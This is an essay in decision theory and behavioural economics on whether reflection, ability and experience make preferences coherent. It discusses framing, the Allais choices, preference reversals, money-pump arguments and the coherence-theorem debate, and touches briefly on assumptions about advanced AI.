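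They broke invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on how the options are described. Kahneman and Tversky report that people often break it even when they answer both versions within a few minutes, and that sophisticated respondents do so as often as naive ones. People are typically puzzled when confronted with their conflicting answers. After rereading the problems, they still want the safe option when the problem describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes lives lost, but they also want their answers to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to a visual illusion and call invariance "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible".

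This is an observation, not an experimental result. The article does not report how many people reacted this way, what the researchers asked them, or what they finally chose. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, is more optimistic. He says that most people who fall for framing effects can be convinced that they decided wrongly, but he gives no count either. Both accounts may be right, since a person can be convinced that something is wrong with their answers and still feel drawn to each of them.

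The comparison with illusions explains why the option that breaks the rule still appeals to people better than it explains why they choose it. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of frame to a change of viewpoint that makes the lower of two mountains look higher. A climber with a map will still see the wrong mountain as higher, but will walk to the right one. Savage likewise changed his answer to the Allais choices while his original answer still attracted him. People can follow a rule even when a persistent intuition makes doing so unpleasant.

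Invariance requires people facing the disease problem to give the same answer both times, but it doesn't determine which answer. Kahneman and Tversky discuss two ways to choose one. People could translate every problem into a standard form before choosing, as business students learn to think in terms of total wealth rather than gains and losses. But it is hard to say whether the standard form for a public health decision should count overall deaths, deaths from all diseases or only deaths from this one. People could also go by the expected number of lives saved, which is 200 under both programmes. Kahneman and Tversky find this criterion somewhat appealing for lives but clearly inadequate for money.

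Some writers deny that it is a fault to respond differently to different descriptions of the same thing. Rizzo and Whitman use an example that the philosopher Frederic Schick took from George Orwell's time in the Spanish civil war. Orwell wanted to shoot fascists, but he did not fire at one who was running with his trousers falling down, because he saw him as a fellow human being. The man was both a fascist and a fellow human being, and Rizzo and Whitman do not think it was irrational for Orwell to act on either description. This defence works for Orwell because he could say that the man's humanity mattered to him, but it does not help Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, who wanted to give the same answer in both versions and so apparently did not think that the wording mattered.

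### Whether the rule or the choice has authority

Suppose a rested participant understands the rule and still endorses it while keeping the choice that breaks it. The argument for coherent values holds only if the rule shows what this person really values and the choice is a lapse.

Savage's idea of error does not establish this. He granted that in one sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but held that in a subtler sense they can. A preference is mistaken if it conflicts with other things the person accepts and they withdraw it once they see the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck similarly define a mistake as a violation that the person would not maintain after understanding its full implications. Someone who understands the implications and keeps both the rule and the violation has not made a mistake by this definition, but has not rejected the rule either. Nielsen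 and Rehbeck accept that it is not obvious how to classify such people.

Gilboa tests rationality by whether people wish to change their behaviour when someone shows them an analysis of it, and he suggests measuring their regret or mental discomfort. For most people the wish to change and the discomfort agree, but they can conflict when a participant endorses a rule and keeps the choice that breaks it. Such a participant seems rational because they do not want to change the choice enough to do so. But if they are as puzzled as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, their discomfort suggests that they are irrational. Gilboa and colleagues later distinguished objective from subjective rationality. A decision is objectively rational if any reasonable person could be convinced that it is right, and subjectively rational if the person making it cannot be convinced that it is wrong. A participant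 may be subjectively rational in keeping both the choice and the rule.

One could object that a test that allows this is too lenient to be very useful. Gilboa answers that rationality is not "a medal of honor". Theorists can use his test to decide whether to teach the classical theory or change it, but not to determine which of two conflicting attitudes expresses the person's values.

The British economist Chris Starmer argued in 2005 that judging that one should follow a rule is different from predicting that one probably will. Milton Friedman and Savage had claimed in 1952 that the intuitive appeal of the axioms is indirect evidence that people obey them, since people would not deliberately break rules they find appealing. This inference requires an extra premise, for example that people rarely break rules they accept, and Friedman and Savage gave neither the premise nor evidence for it.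 People can also obey a rule without thinking that they should, so their obedience does not show that they endorse it.

The Ohio results count against the missing premise, because people who had selected an axiom broke it no less often than people who had declined it. A defender of the axioms can answer that the reconciliation stage supplies the link by showing people their judgement and their behaviour together. This is a good answer for the conflicts people resolved, but in those they left unresolved, the judgement and the choice remained unconnected even after that stage.

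Another objection is to economists using such results to decide what is good for people. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that if a person wants to follow independence, a policymaker might make them better off by giving them something they would not have chosen. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this kind of reasoning in a 2016 article on the "inner rational agent". They argued that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly consistent chooser inside a faulty psychology, and try to work out what that chooser wants by removing the effects of the faults. But nobody has shown that such a chooser exists. Suppose someone picks cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even without any errors of reasoning, they might still want whatever is in front of them, because the desire did not come from an error.

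One reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account of preference, in which a preference is a comparison of options that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant and rests on their judgement about what they have most reason to do. A choice made on impulse does not reveal a preference in this sense, so a considered rule would outrank it. Ferreira objects, in the working paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, that sometimes a feeling or a matter of taste is all that is relevant to a choice. This seems particularly true of small lotteries, where many people have no reason for their choice beyond liking one option more.

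Nielsen and Rehbeck can also reply that they do not assume an inner agent, since they ask people what they want. This defends their claim about choices people revised to follow the rule, but it doesn't justify a policymaker in overriding a choice that someone was just asked about and decided to keep.

Ferreira proposes asking people which of their inconsistencies they identify with. Identifying with a preference means, roughly, judging it favourably and wanting to act on it. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't does not identify with her craving. By contrast, a man who is cautious with money as a father and daring with it as a businessman may approve of himself in both roles, although no stable ranking of gambles fits all his choices. Ferreira would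 call only the smoker's behaviour a mistake. He applies the same distinction to changes over time, since people may welcome some of the ways experience has changed what they want and resent others.

Ferreira's question would help with the unresolved conflicts, because it separates people who disown the choice from people who stand by it. But choosing a rule for one's own choices is already something like a second-order preference, and the participants had stated that preference by the time they kept the choices that broke the rule. If asked whether they identify with the rule or the choice, some would probably say both. The question would identify these people, but it wouldn't settle which attitude should take priority, and it is hard to see why an attitude should have more authority just because it is about another attitude.

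When a person knowingly keeps a choice that breaks a rule they endorse, none of these accounts gives either the rule or the choice authority over the other. Support for premise 2 therefore has to come from the conflicts people repaired, not the ones they left in place.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

Three changes to the Ohio design would help show why people leave conflicts unresolved. After someone keeps both the rule and the choice that breaks it, the experimenter could offer, for a small fee, to apply the rule automatically to their next ten choices of the same kind. The experimenter could also show them the same conflict again a week later, at the start of a session. Finally, the experimenter could replace the coloured circles with a clearer explanation, such as a table of the chances of winning at least each amount.

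| Reason for keeping both | Pays for the rule to decide? | A week later | After a clearer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | No, if paying saves no effort | Resolves the conflict | Little change |
| Misunderstanding | Hard to predict | Leaves it again | Resolves the conflict |
| Weakness of will | Yes | Leaves it again | Little change |
| Undecided | No | May resolve it either way | May resolve it either way |
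| A rule with exceptions | Not for this kind of choice | Leaves it again | Little change |
| Persistent intuition | Perhaps | Feels both pulls again | Little change |

Nielsen and Rehbeck did not measure how much people would pay to follow a rule, which they list as an open question. People in their second group had to pay a dollar to escape the rule, so those who didn't pay may simply have been saving money. Charging people to be bound by the rule would be more informative, because nobody would pay that fee just to save money. The experimenter would have to make sure that refusing didn't mean extra work, or the fee would partly measure how much people wanted to avoid that work.

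The delayed test also needs a comparison group that answers the same questions again without seeing the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues' students had far fewer conflicts by the end of a second session, but the researchers never asked them to endorse a rule, so the experiment does not show what happens after someone deliberately keeps both a rule and a choice that breaks it.

Asking people for their reasons would help separate those who believe the rule has an exception from those who feel drawn to both the rule and the choice that breaks it. People who believe in an exception should be able to describe it and predict which new lotteries it covers. People who feel drawn to both should say that the rule is right even for the lotteries where their choices break it. Each test should also include the absurd rules. If people pay as much to follow the reverse of independence as to follow independence,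 the fee does not measure endorsement.

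## Whether more ability and more time make people more consistent

People who left a conflict unresolved in the Ohio experiment might have resolved it if they had been more intelligent or had thought for longer. The argument for coherent values makes a similar assumption on a much larger scale, and its third premise names intelligence, time and feedback as aids to reflection. Researchers have studied all three, but because they cannot make participants more intelligent, they have to compare people who differ in ability.

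### Ability and the textbook answers

Slovic and Tversky suggested in 1974 that the better people understand an axiom, the more readily they accept it. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, called this the understanding/acceptance principle. They tested it by checking whether more able and more reflective people gave the textbook answers more often, and by showing people arguments for and against those answers to see which way their answers shifted. If more understanding brings people closer to a rule, those who break it have probably missed something. Otherwise, the rule may be the wrong one for the problem.

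The principle held for several tasks. In experiments published the year before, the same two psychologists had compared students' scores on reasoning tasks with their scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. The correlations for individual tasks ranged in size from 0.17 to 0.47. A combined score for seven tasks correlated 0.55 with the SAT, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between students. However, success on reasoning puzzles is only indirect evidence about the axioms, because a syllogism has a correct conclusion regardless of what anyone wants, whereas the choice between a certain million and a gamble depends on the person's tastes.

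The principle did badly on some questions about probability. In one, one person in 1,000 has AIDS, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Students had to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease. Among 1,000 people, about one has it and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the chance is just under 2%. Students who put it above 90% scored higher on ability than those who put it below 10%, and explaining the standard answer moved few people toward it. Stanovich and West suggest that such results may indicate that the standard rule does not suit the problem. The arithmetic here is hard to dispute, though, so it is more likely that many able students made the same mistake.

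In his reply *The understanding/acceptance principle: I understand it, but don't accept it*, the psychologist David Hardman (2001) saw little evidence that the principle can help anyone decide between rival theories of rationality. Allais could likewise have said that he understood the independence axiom but didn't accept it.

### Cognitive reflection and the Allais choices

Several studies of risky choice measure ability with the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each of its three questions has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Frederick found that scores on the test correlated with SAT scores at 0.44. The test probably measures both ability and the habit of checking a first answer.

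In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) gave the test to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Accountants work with numbers every day, and their training covers expected value and expected utility. About a third of each group answered all three questions correctly, compared with 17% in Frederick's earlier samples.

Everyone answered two framing problems, one about a disease and one about a business. One problem described its outcomes as gains and the other as losses. The framing effect is the difference between how many people took the gamble when they read about losses and how many did when they read about gains.

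| Correct answers on the reflection test | Framing effect, students (percentage points) | Framing effect, accountants (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 33 |
| 1 | 38 | 30 |
| 2 | 36 | 56 |
| 3 | 44 | 25 |

Among the students, higher scorers showed larger framing effects. The accountants' results showed no clear trend, and with only about 50 to 80 accountants at each score, the figure of 56 may be partly due to chance. But the framing effect was statistically significant at every score in both groups.

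Reyna and colleagues explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people take in both the exact numbers and a simple gist of each option. When the problem describes lives saved, the gist is that one programme will save some people and the other may save nobody. When it describes deaths, the gist is that some people will die under one programme and perhaps nobody will under the other. Because the expected numbers are equal, people choose by the gist, and being good at arithmetic doesn't help them choose consistently.

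Other researchers think that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The two versions would then not be equivalent, and people who answered them differently would not be contradicting themselves. Careful readers might be more likely to notice this implied meaning. But the instructions in this experiment specified that all numbers were exact, and earlier work found framing effects even among people who read the versions as equivalent, so this reading cannot fully explain the effect.

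The same participants also made Allais's two choices. The share taking the riskier lottery was 36 percentage points higher in the second choice than in the first among students, and 30 points higher among accountants. At least that percentage of each group must have given the Allais answers, since people who gave the reverse pattern lower the figure. The rise was about the same at every score on the reflection test (p = 0.87 for a difference). People who answered all three test questions correctly took the riskier lottery more often in both choices and were more confident in their answers.

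These results concern choices people made without anyone pointing out a conflict. The two framing problems covered different subjects, so participants had little chance of noticing one themselves. More able people could be just as inconsistent at first but quicker to accept a correction.

### Which answer abler people change

Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at this in their online study of independence, whose participants also answered ten questions of the cognitive reflection kind.

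| Score on the reflection questions | Changed choices to fit independence | Dropped independence | Resolved the conflict in one of these ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 36% | 17% | 53% |
| Above average | 27% | 30% | 57% |

Higher scorers resolved their conflicts about as often as lower scorers but were much more willing to give up the axiom. Someone who drops independence and keeps their choices has removed the conflict, but in a way that leads away from coherence. For every additional correct answer, the odds that a person changed their choices, as opposed to dropping the axiom, fell by about 13%, after allowing for how well they understood the experiment. (This figure is a conversion of the study's regression coefficient.)

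One explanation is that low scorers trusted their own choices less and deferred to the rule. If so, they should have deferred to the opposite of independence too, but Nielsen and Rehbeck found no significant link between scores and how people handled conflicts with that rule. This is some evidence against simple deference, though there were fewer than half as many of these conflicts, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed. Another explanation is that high scorers had better reasons for their original choices, such as Allais's reason for valuing certainty, but participants were not asked for their reasons. The result is also only a correlation, and high scorers may differ from low scorers in confidence or patience with the task.

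The evidence on budget choices more clearly suggests that people with more ability are more consistent. In a 2014 study, *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman had more than a thousand Dutch adults each make 25 decisions about dividing a budget between two assets, only one of which would pay out. The prices changed each time, so the economists could check whether a single ranking of portfolios explained all 25 decisions. Better-educated people's choices came closer to fitting a single ranking. Education is an imperfect measure of ability, though, and it may have improved people's consistency directly.

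A person can have a single ranking of portfolios without satisfying independence. Someone who follows Buchak's formula, for example, could pass the budget test perfectly. The Ohio results also distinguished having a stable ranking from satisfying independence. Greater ability may therefore help people settle on a stable ranking without bringing them closer to expected utility.

### Time to think

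More time could help people by letting them think more or by letting them see how their choices turn out. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, separated the two with lotteries that test for the common ratio effect. People show this effect when, for example, they choose a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30.

According to the codebook that Van de Kuilen and Wakker published with their data, each participant made 15 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Choices converged to expected utility in the group that got feedback, and converged less in the group that got none and could learn only by thinking. The weaker convergence without feedback agrees with the weak improvement on independence in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment.

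Van de Kuilen and Wakker conclude that violations like Allais's are less pronounced than people often think, provided that genuine preferences are the ones people have after proper learning. A sceptic can question that proviso, because people may learn how to handle repeated small bets without changing their attitude to certainty. Someone who watches a series of draws may begin to choose by average payoff, which is sensible for repeated bets. Choosing this way always satisfies independence, so their choices will look like expected utility. But the same person might still take the certain million if it were offered once in a lifetime.

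People also respond differently to experience. Harman et al. (2015) had participants make Allais choices repeatedly, from experience, and some still reversed their preference between the two choices. Consistent participants explored more, chose the better-paying option more often, and reacted differently after a rare outcome. The experiment does not establish that exploring made them consistent, because careful people may both explore more and choose consistently.

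Thinking harder about a single question can even make people less consistent. In five studies that Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis reported in 2009, people who deliberated before giving their opinions of various items judged the same items less consistently when asked again than people who went by their first impressions. The studies measured how stable people's opinions were and did not test any axiom. Dijksterhuis had also claimed that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after deliberating, but Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested this on 399 people in 2015 and found no such advantage. Their result does not refute the 2009 studies, which measured something different, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on them.

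Better evidence comes from professional philosophers, who probably spend more time than anyone on imaginary dilemmas. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers a version of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem and some trolley problems, which ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. The wording and order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as those of academics from other fields. The experimenters made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but the effects were no smaller for them. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the issue, or that their opinion had been stable before the experiment.

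The delay was short, and "stable" was the philosophers' own description. A more important limitation is that participants in the delay group had to imagine the other versions of a case. Benjamin and colleagues' students, by contrast, saw their two answers on one screen and removed most of their conflicts. Extra time may do little for consistency if people spend it on one question at a time, because a contradiction involves the answers to at least two questions.

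### Learning what one wants and learning not to lose

Feedback can also take the form of a loss. Preference reversals are the usual setting for this. They involve two bets of similar value, for example:

- The likely bet: a 90% chance of $10
- The long shot: a 20% chance of $50

Many people choose a likely bet over a long shot, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a woman does this, pricing the likely bet at $8 and the long shot at $12. A trader sells her the long shot for $12. He then offers to swap it for the likely bet, and she accepts because she prefers it. He buys the likely bet back for $8. She has agreed to every step, but she has lost $4 and owns no bet. This is called a money pump, and the trader can repeat it as long as her answers stay the same.

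Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against people in this way, and the reversals became less common. In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren traded against people in one setting while asking them about other bets in a second setting, where nobody exploited their answers. Reversals declined in both settings, mostly because people changed the prices they named rather than which bet they chose.

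The decline in the second setting suggests that people were not just protecting themselves from the trader in front of them, but they may still not have found out what the bets were worth to them. The woman in the example can become consistent and stop her losses by lowering her price for the long shot to $7, by raising her price for the likely bet to $13, or by deciding that she prefers the long shot. She can tell from the trader's profits that something has to change, but not which answer was wrong. If she lowers the price because overstating it had cost her money, she has learned a way to avoid losses.

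Other experiments have reduced reversals without exploiting anyone. In one, people bid for the bets in an auction and saw the results immediately. They showed the usual reversals in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices. People who instead priced the bets individually, without rival bidders, showed about as many reversals as the auction group in the first round but more in the fifth, so repetition alone had less effect than the market. The auction also gave people some idea of what others thought a bet was worth, so part of the change may have been imitation.

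In another experiment, participants watched a series of lotteries played out before they made any decisions, and the reversals effectively disappeared. This is probably the best evidence that people can become consistent by learning about their options, because the participants lost nothing and had no opponents. Someone who has seen a 20% chance fail repeatedly knows better what they would be buying. But the participants may have picked up the habit of estimating an average payoff and used it for both the price and the choice.

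Why people become consistent matters to the argument for coherent values. If they do so because they understand the options better, there is some reason to think their final preferences are what they wanted all along. If they do so to avoid losing money, their new answers show only that they dislike being exploited. An experimenter could help distinguish these explanations by trading against half of the participants and letting the other half watch the lotteries. If people in both groups were learning what they wanted, those who started with similar answers should end up with similar prices and choices. If the first group was only avoiding losses, its members should settle on whichever change stopped the losses soonest.

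### Why more sophisticated creatures may be less coherent

The comparisons so far have been between people, who differ rather little in ability. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made a much broader comparison to test an assumption behind some fears about AI, that a more intelligent system will pursue its goals more coherently. His own hypothesis was that "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess", meaning that more intelligent systems are less coherent.

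Fourteen scientists he knew volunteered. Four of them listed 60 entries, made up of animals and other organisms, well-known people, human institutions and machine learning models. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six ranked them by coherence, judging among other things how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of one fixed utility function. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Within each of three groups, living creatures, institutions and machine learning models, the entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

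Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment, and it is weak evidence about coherence itself. The six people who ranked coherence disagreed widely, so they may have understood the question differently. They also relied on general knowledge and did not measure anyone's choices. As Sohl-Dickstein points out, a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of what a crow is doing. The survey mainly shows that a small group of scientists associates intelligence with incoherent behaviour.

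There are theoretical reasons to think the association could be real. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a similar puzzle, which is that finding an incoherent rat is noteworthy, while people have violated nearly every axiom proposed. He argues that creatures with limited minds often have to give up some coherence to make better decisions.

His example is a person choosing between three cars, all with automatic transmission:

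| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

One simple method is to buy the cheapest car and compare safety only if the prices are equal. This method never produces a circle, but it is silly, since a buyer using it would give up three stars of safety to save a trivial sum. A better method ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star. A buyer using this method picks A over B and B over C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, which is too large a difference to ignore, so the buyer picks C over A. The buyer's choices now run in a circle, even though this method is more sensible.

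Thorstad identifies two general causes of inconsistency. The first is having a variety of strategies. This lets people deal with more kinds of problem, but they may apply different strategies to similar problems and get conflicting answers. For example, someone could reverse their preference between two bets because they start from the prize when naming a price for each and from the odds when choosing between them. The second cause is complexity. More elaborate thinking often leads to better decisions, but it also allows errors, such as framing effects, that a simpler rule would avoid.

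A person with enough time could avoid the problem with the cars. Suppose they decide that each safety star is worth $500 and subtract that from the price. A then costs the equivalent of $17,000, B $17,350 and C $17,300. This method takes safety into account and always gives a consistent ranking. But it takes effort to set an exchange rate for every feature of every choice, so people with limited time use rougher methods. Thorstad accepts that his argument depends on such limits. For creatures without them, he says, the dispute is mostly about why coherence matters and much less about whether they should be coherent.

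His account is therefore compatible with the third premise, but it suggests that ability and coherence need not rise together. A creature that gains a little ability may acquire new strategies faster than it can check them against one another, though with far more ability it might check them all. Sohl-Dickstein similarly says that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent.

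### How far the results extend

If the relationship between ability and consistency can change direction, a trend within the ordinary human range is weak evidence of what happens far beyond it. That range is narrow. For example, about a third of Reyna and colleagues' participants got the top score on the cognitive reflection test, which requires three correct answers. Idealised reflection involves abilities far greater than theirs, so even a strong correlation with test scores could not show what people with such abilities would choose.

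Comparisons between people also don't test the change that the premise describes, in which one person gains ability. High and low scorers also differ in education, temperament and taste, so a high scorer's greater consistency doesn't mean that a low scorer would be equally consistent with more ability, or would become consistent by making the same changes.

Most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, and the longest interval in Benjamin and colleagues' study was four weeks. The accountants and philosophers had years of relevant training, but they were not randomly assigned to their professions, and they spent most of those years on other things. A more direct test would take people with known inconsistencies, teach a random half of them to look for conflicts among their own choices, and retest everyone after a year with new lotteries and decisions from ordinary life. Even a large improvement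 would show only the effect of a year's practice on people with ordinary memories and limited patience.

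## Whether full reflection would remove every inconsistency

Someone who understood everything relevant to their choices would not make slips or misread anything. They could see every inconsistency left in their preferences and decide whether to keep it. The argument for coherent values depends on the assumption that they would always want to remove it. The main reason to think so is that inconsistency makes people lose things they care about, most clearly when their preferences form a cycle.

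### Three swaps and three pennies

Suppose a person owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers three swaps at a penny each.

| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | 1 penny |
| Second | C | B | 2 pennies |
| Third | B | A | 3 pennies |

As with the likely bet and the long shot, the person agrees to every step and still loses money. They end up owning A again, with three pennies less than they started with.

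*Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, gives an example with more familiar motives. In 1955 a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. The candidate therefore pays $20 for each swap from full professor to assistant, then to associate, then back to full professor, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

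The argument assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y would give up something, however small, to have X instead. Otherwise the person could escape the argument by never giving anything up. The assumption seems safe, since someone who wouldn't give up a hundredth of a penny to have X instead of Y hardly prefers it.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines preferring onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. About to receive a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches for free to onion and then back to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he would have had anyway, minus a penny. Yudkowsky calls this a "dominated strategy", meaning that another available strategy does strictly better.

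Yudkowsky extends the idea to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. This is a mistake however much Alice likes oranges, because she bought them at four apples each and sold them for two or three. If no fixed set of exchange rates fits a person's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would give them more of one thing and no less of anything else. Yudkowsky believes that a large set of "coherence theorems" generalises this result, so that anyone who avoids defeating themselves in such ways behaves as if they were maximising expected utility.

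### What the simple pump leaves out

The three-penny pump works only on people who don't look ahead. Suppose the owner of A knows all three offers are coming. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore pays one penny to swap A for C, which she prefers, and stops there.

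Gustafsson accepts this and changes the offers. The trader now makes up to three of them, and leaves as soon as the owner of A accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay a penny.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would then get her B, and she prefers A minus a penny to B. She pays the penny immediately, though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Looking ahead doesn't prevent this, because she foresees that if she refused the first offer, she would accept the second.

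Probably no one will ever make her these offers. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, since whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. That may be right about rationality, but a person deciding which preferences to give up can reasonably ask how often those preferences will lose them money. She may also think the money well spent if she enjoys making a waiter swap pizzas for hours. The argument would then be wrong about what she is buying, because she would be paying for the fun of trading.

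A more important gap is that a person whose preferences contain no cycles can still have no utility function, so the other axioms need their own arguments.

### Whether a theorem requires coherence

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem fills this gap. Writers on AI had often claimed that certain theorems prove that anyone whose choices do not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them has this conclusion.

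- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with a utility function. It does not mention losses or exploitation. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which also derives the person's probabilities from their preferences.
- Dutch book arguments show that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose for certain. They restrict what people believe and leave their preferences alone.
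- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money pump arguments show that people who violate the axioms can be led into losses, but only under substantive assumptions about how people choose. A person can reject those assumptions without making a mathematical error.

One critic replied that every theorem has premises, and proposed that someone with complete preferences who never pursues a dominated strategy must act as if maximising expected utility. Thornley agreed, so some of the dispute was about what counts as a coherence theorem. But the proposal assumes complete preferences, while the earlier claims had suggested that avoiding losses was enough.

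The agreed statement also needs continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the second bar. This person would pay a fixed amount to avoid a risk of death, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or a billion times smaller. That may be excessive, but they get a little safety for their money, so they are not paying for something they could have kept for free.

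### Options that do not compare

Completeness matters most, because people who lack a preference have nothing to correct. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers the egg with a dollar bill to the egg alone, but, as with the two careers, the small bonus doesn't give her a preference between the egg and the album.

Suppose she owns A+. A trader offers her B, and she might accept, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers her A for B, and she might accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg without the dollar, when she could have kept both.

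At each step she would be equally happy to refuse, so she isn't driven to this loss as she would be if her preferences were cyclic. Thornley shows that she can avoid it by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she has turned down A+ to get B, she then refuses to trade B for A. She loses nothing by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer A to B.

A simpler policy is to swap only for something she strictly prefers. That also blocks this trader, but it fails if the offers come in another order. If she starts with A and can reach A+ only by first taking B, the simpler policy keeps her at A. Someone who looks ahead and follows Thornley's policy would take B, knowing that she could then have A+.

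Thornley also argues that the policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she looks ahead. Suppose she turns down X and then chooses between Y and Z. She would have turned down X only if at least one of them was no worse than X. The policy could conflict with her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z but it ruled out Y for being worse than X. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, so she would not have turned down X.

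Gustafsson objects to policies that look backwards. When the person chooses between A and B, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, and he thinks regretting it is like worrying about a sunk cost. He holds that whether a choice is rational should depend only on the options still available. Taking A is therefore not a mistake, so the mistake must have been the first swap. He concludes that a careful person would refuse that swap, and constructs a longer series of offers in which this caution leads her to pay for something she could have kept.

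Thornley's policy also blocks the longer series, so the disagreement is about whether the chooser may consider what she has turned down. The complaint against her is that she ended the evening with less than she could have kept. Gustafsson's position seems a little odd, because it judges her by the whole evening but forbids her to consider the earlier part when she chooses. Gustafsson can reply that the fault lies in the chooser's preferences, which exposed her to the loss. But if she can prevent the loss just by remembering what she gave up, it is hard to see why she should change her preferences.

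A side effect of the policy is that after giving up A+ for B, she will treat B as if it were better than A. If she turned down enough options, her behaviour would look like that of someone with complete preferences, though Thornley thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for a different purpose, predicting how advanced AI systems will behave. Bales defines a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another. That definition is less suitable for a person asking what she values, since she can choose the album every time without thinking it better than the egg.

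Gustafsson also argues that completeness is less demanding than it sounds. A person doesn't need to have ranked every pair of options, only to have a method that would rank any two if she compared them, as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. But the owner of the egg has already compared it with the album, and her method didn't rank them. More thought might produce a ranking, but the money-pump argument doesn't show that it must.

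### Whether the loss is a reason to change

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned the original money pump argument against cyclic preferences. Losing three pennies is bad by the person's own standards, but each swap that led to the loss was an improvement by those same standards. The person could conclude that they should give up the cycle because it costs money, or that losing the money is fine because it came about through improvements. Grace asked why the person should draw the first conclusion rather than the second.

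Her example makes the problem look worse. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They would exchange two apples for $4 and then $4 for four apples, so two apples are worth as much to them as four. By repeating such trades, they can move between any two combinations of apples and money and remain indifferent. The same applies to anything else they would exchange for money, much as every statement follows from a contradiction in logic. If everything has the same value to them, they have as much reason to become less coherent as more coherent.

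Grace did not think people are like this. Slightly incoherent people don't seem indifferent to everything, and her impression was that they become more coherent over time. She allowed that an incoherence might stay within one area, and she wanted an explanation of why people move in one direction.

One reply to her starts from how cycles arise. Suppose someone wins a prize and can have:

- A: five lovely plates
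- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five ordinary plates

Someone choosing among three sets of plates might take B over A because B has more plates, C over B because C's plates are nicer on average, and A over C for the same reason. This example is invented, but it fits the way people attend to different features in different comparisons. If this person paid 25 cents for each swap, they would soon notice that they had the same plates as three swaps earlier and 75 cents less. They would then have no reason to continue and a reason to distrust the judgements that led them in a circle.

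This is a good reply when the cycle depends on shifting attention, but it is weaker against someone who still has the cycle after considering all the features together. Grace could say that this person is trusting one comparison over three others.

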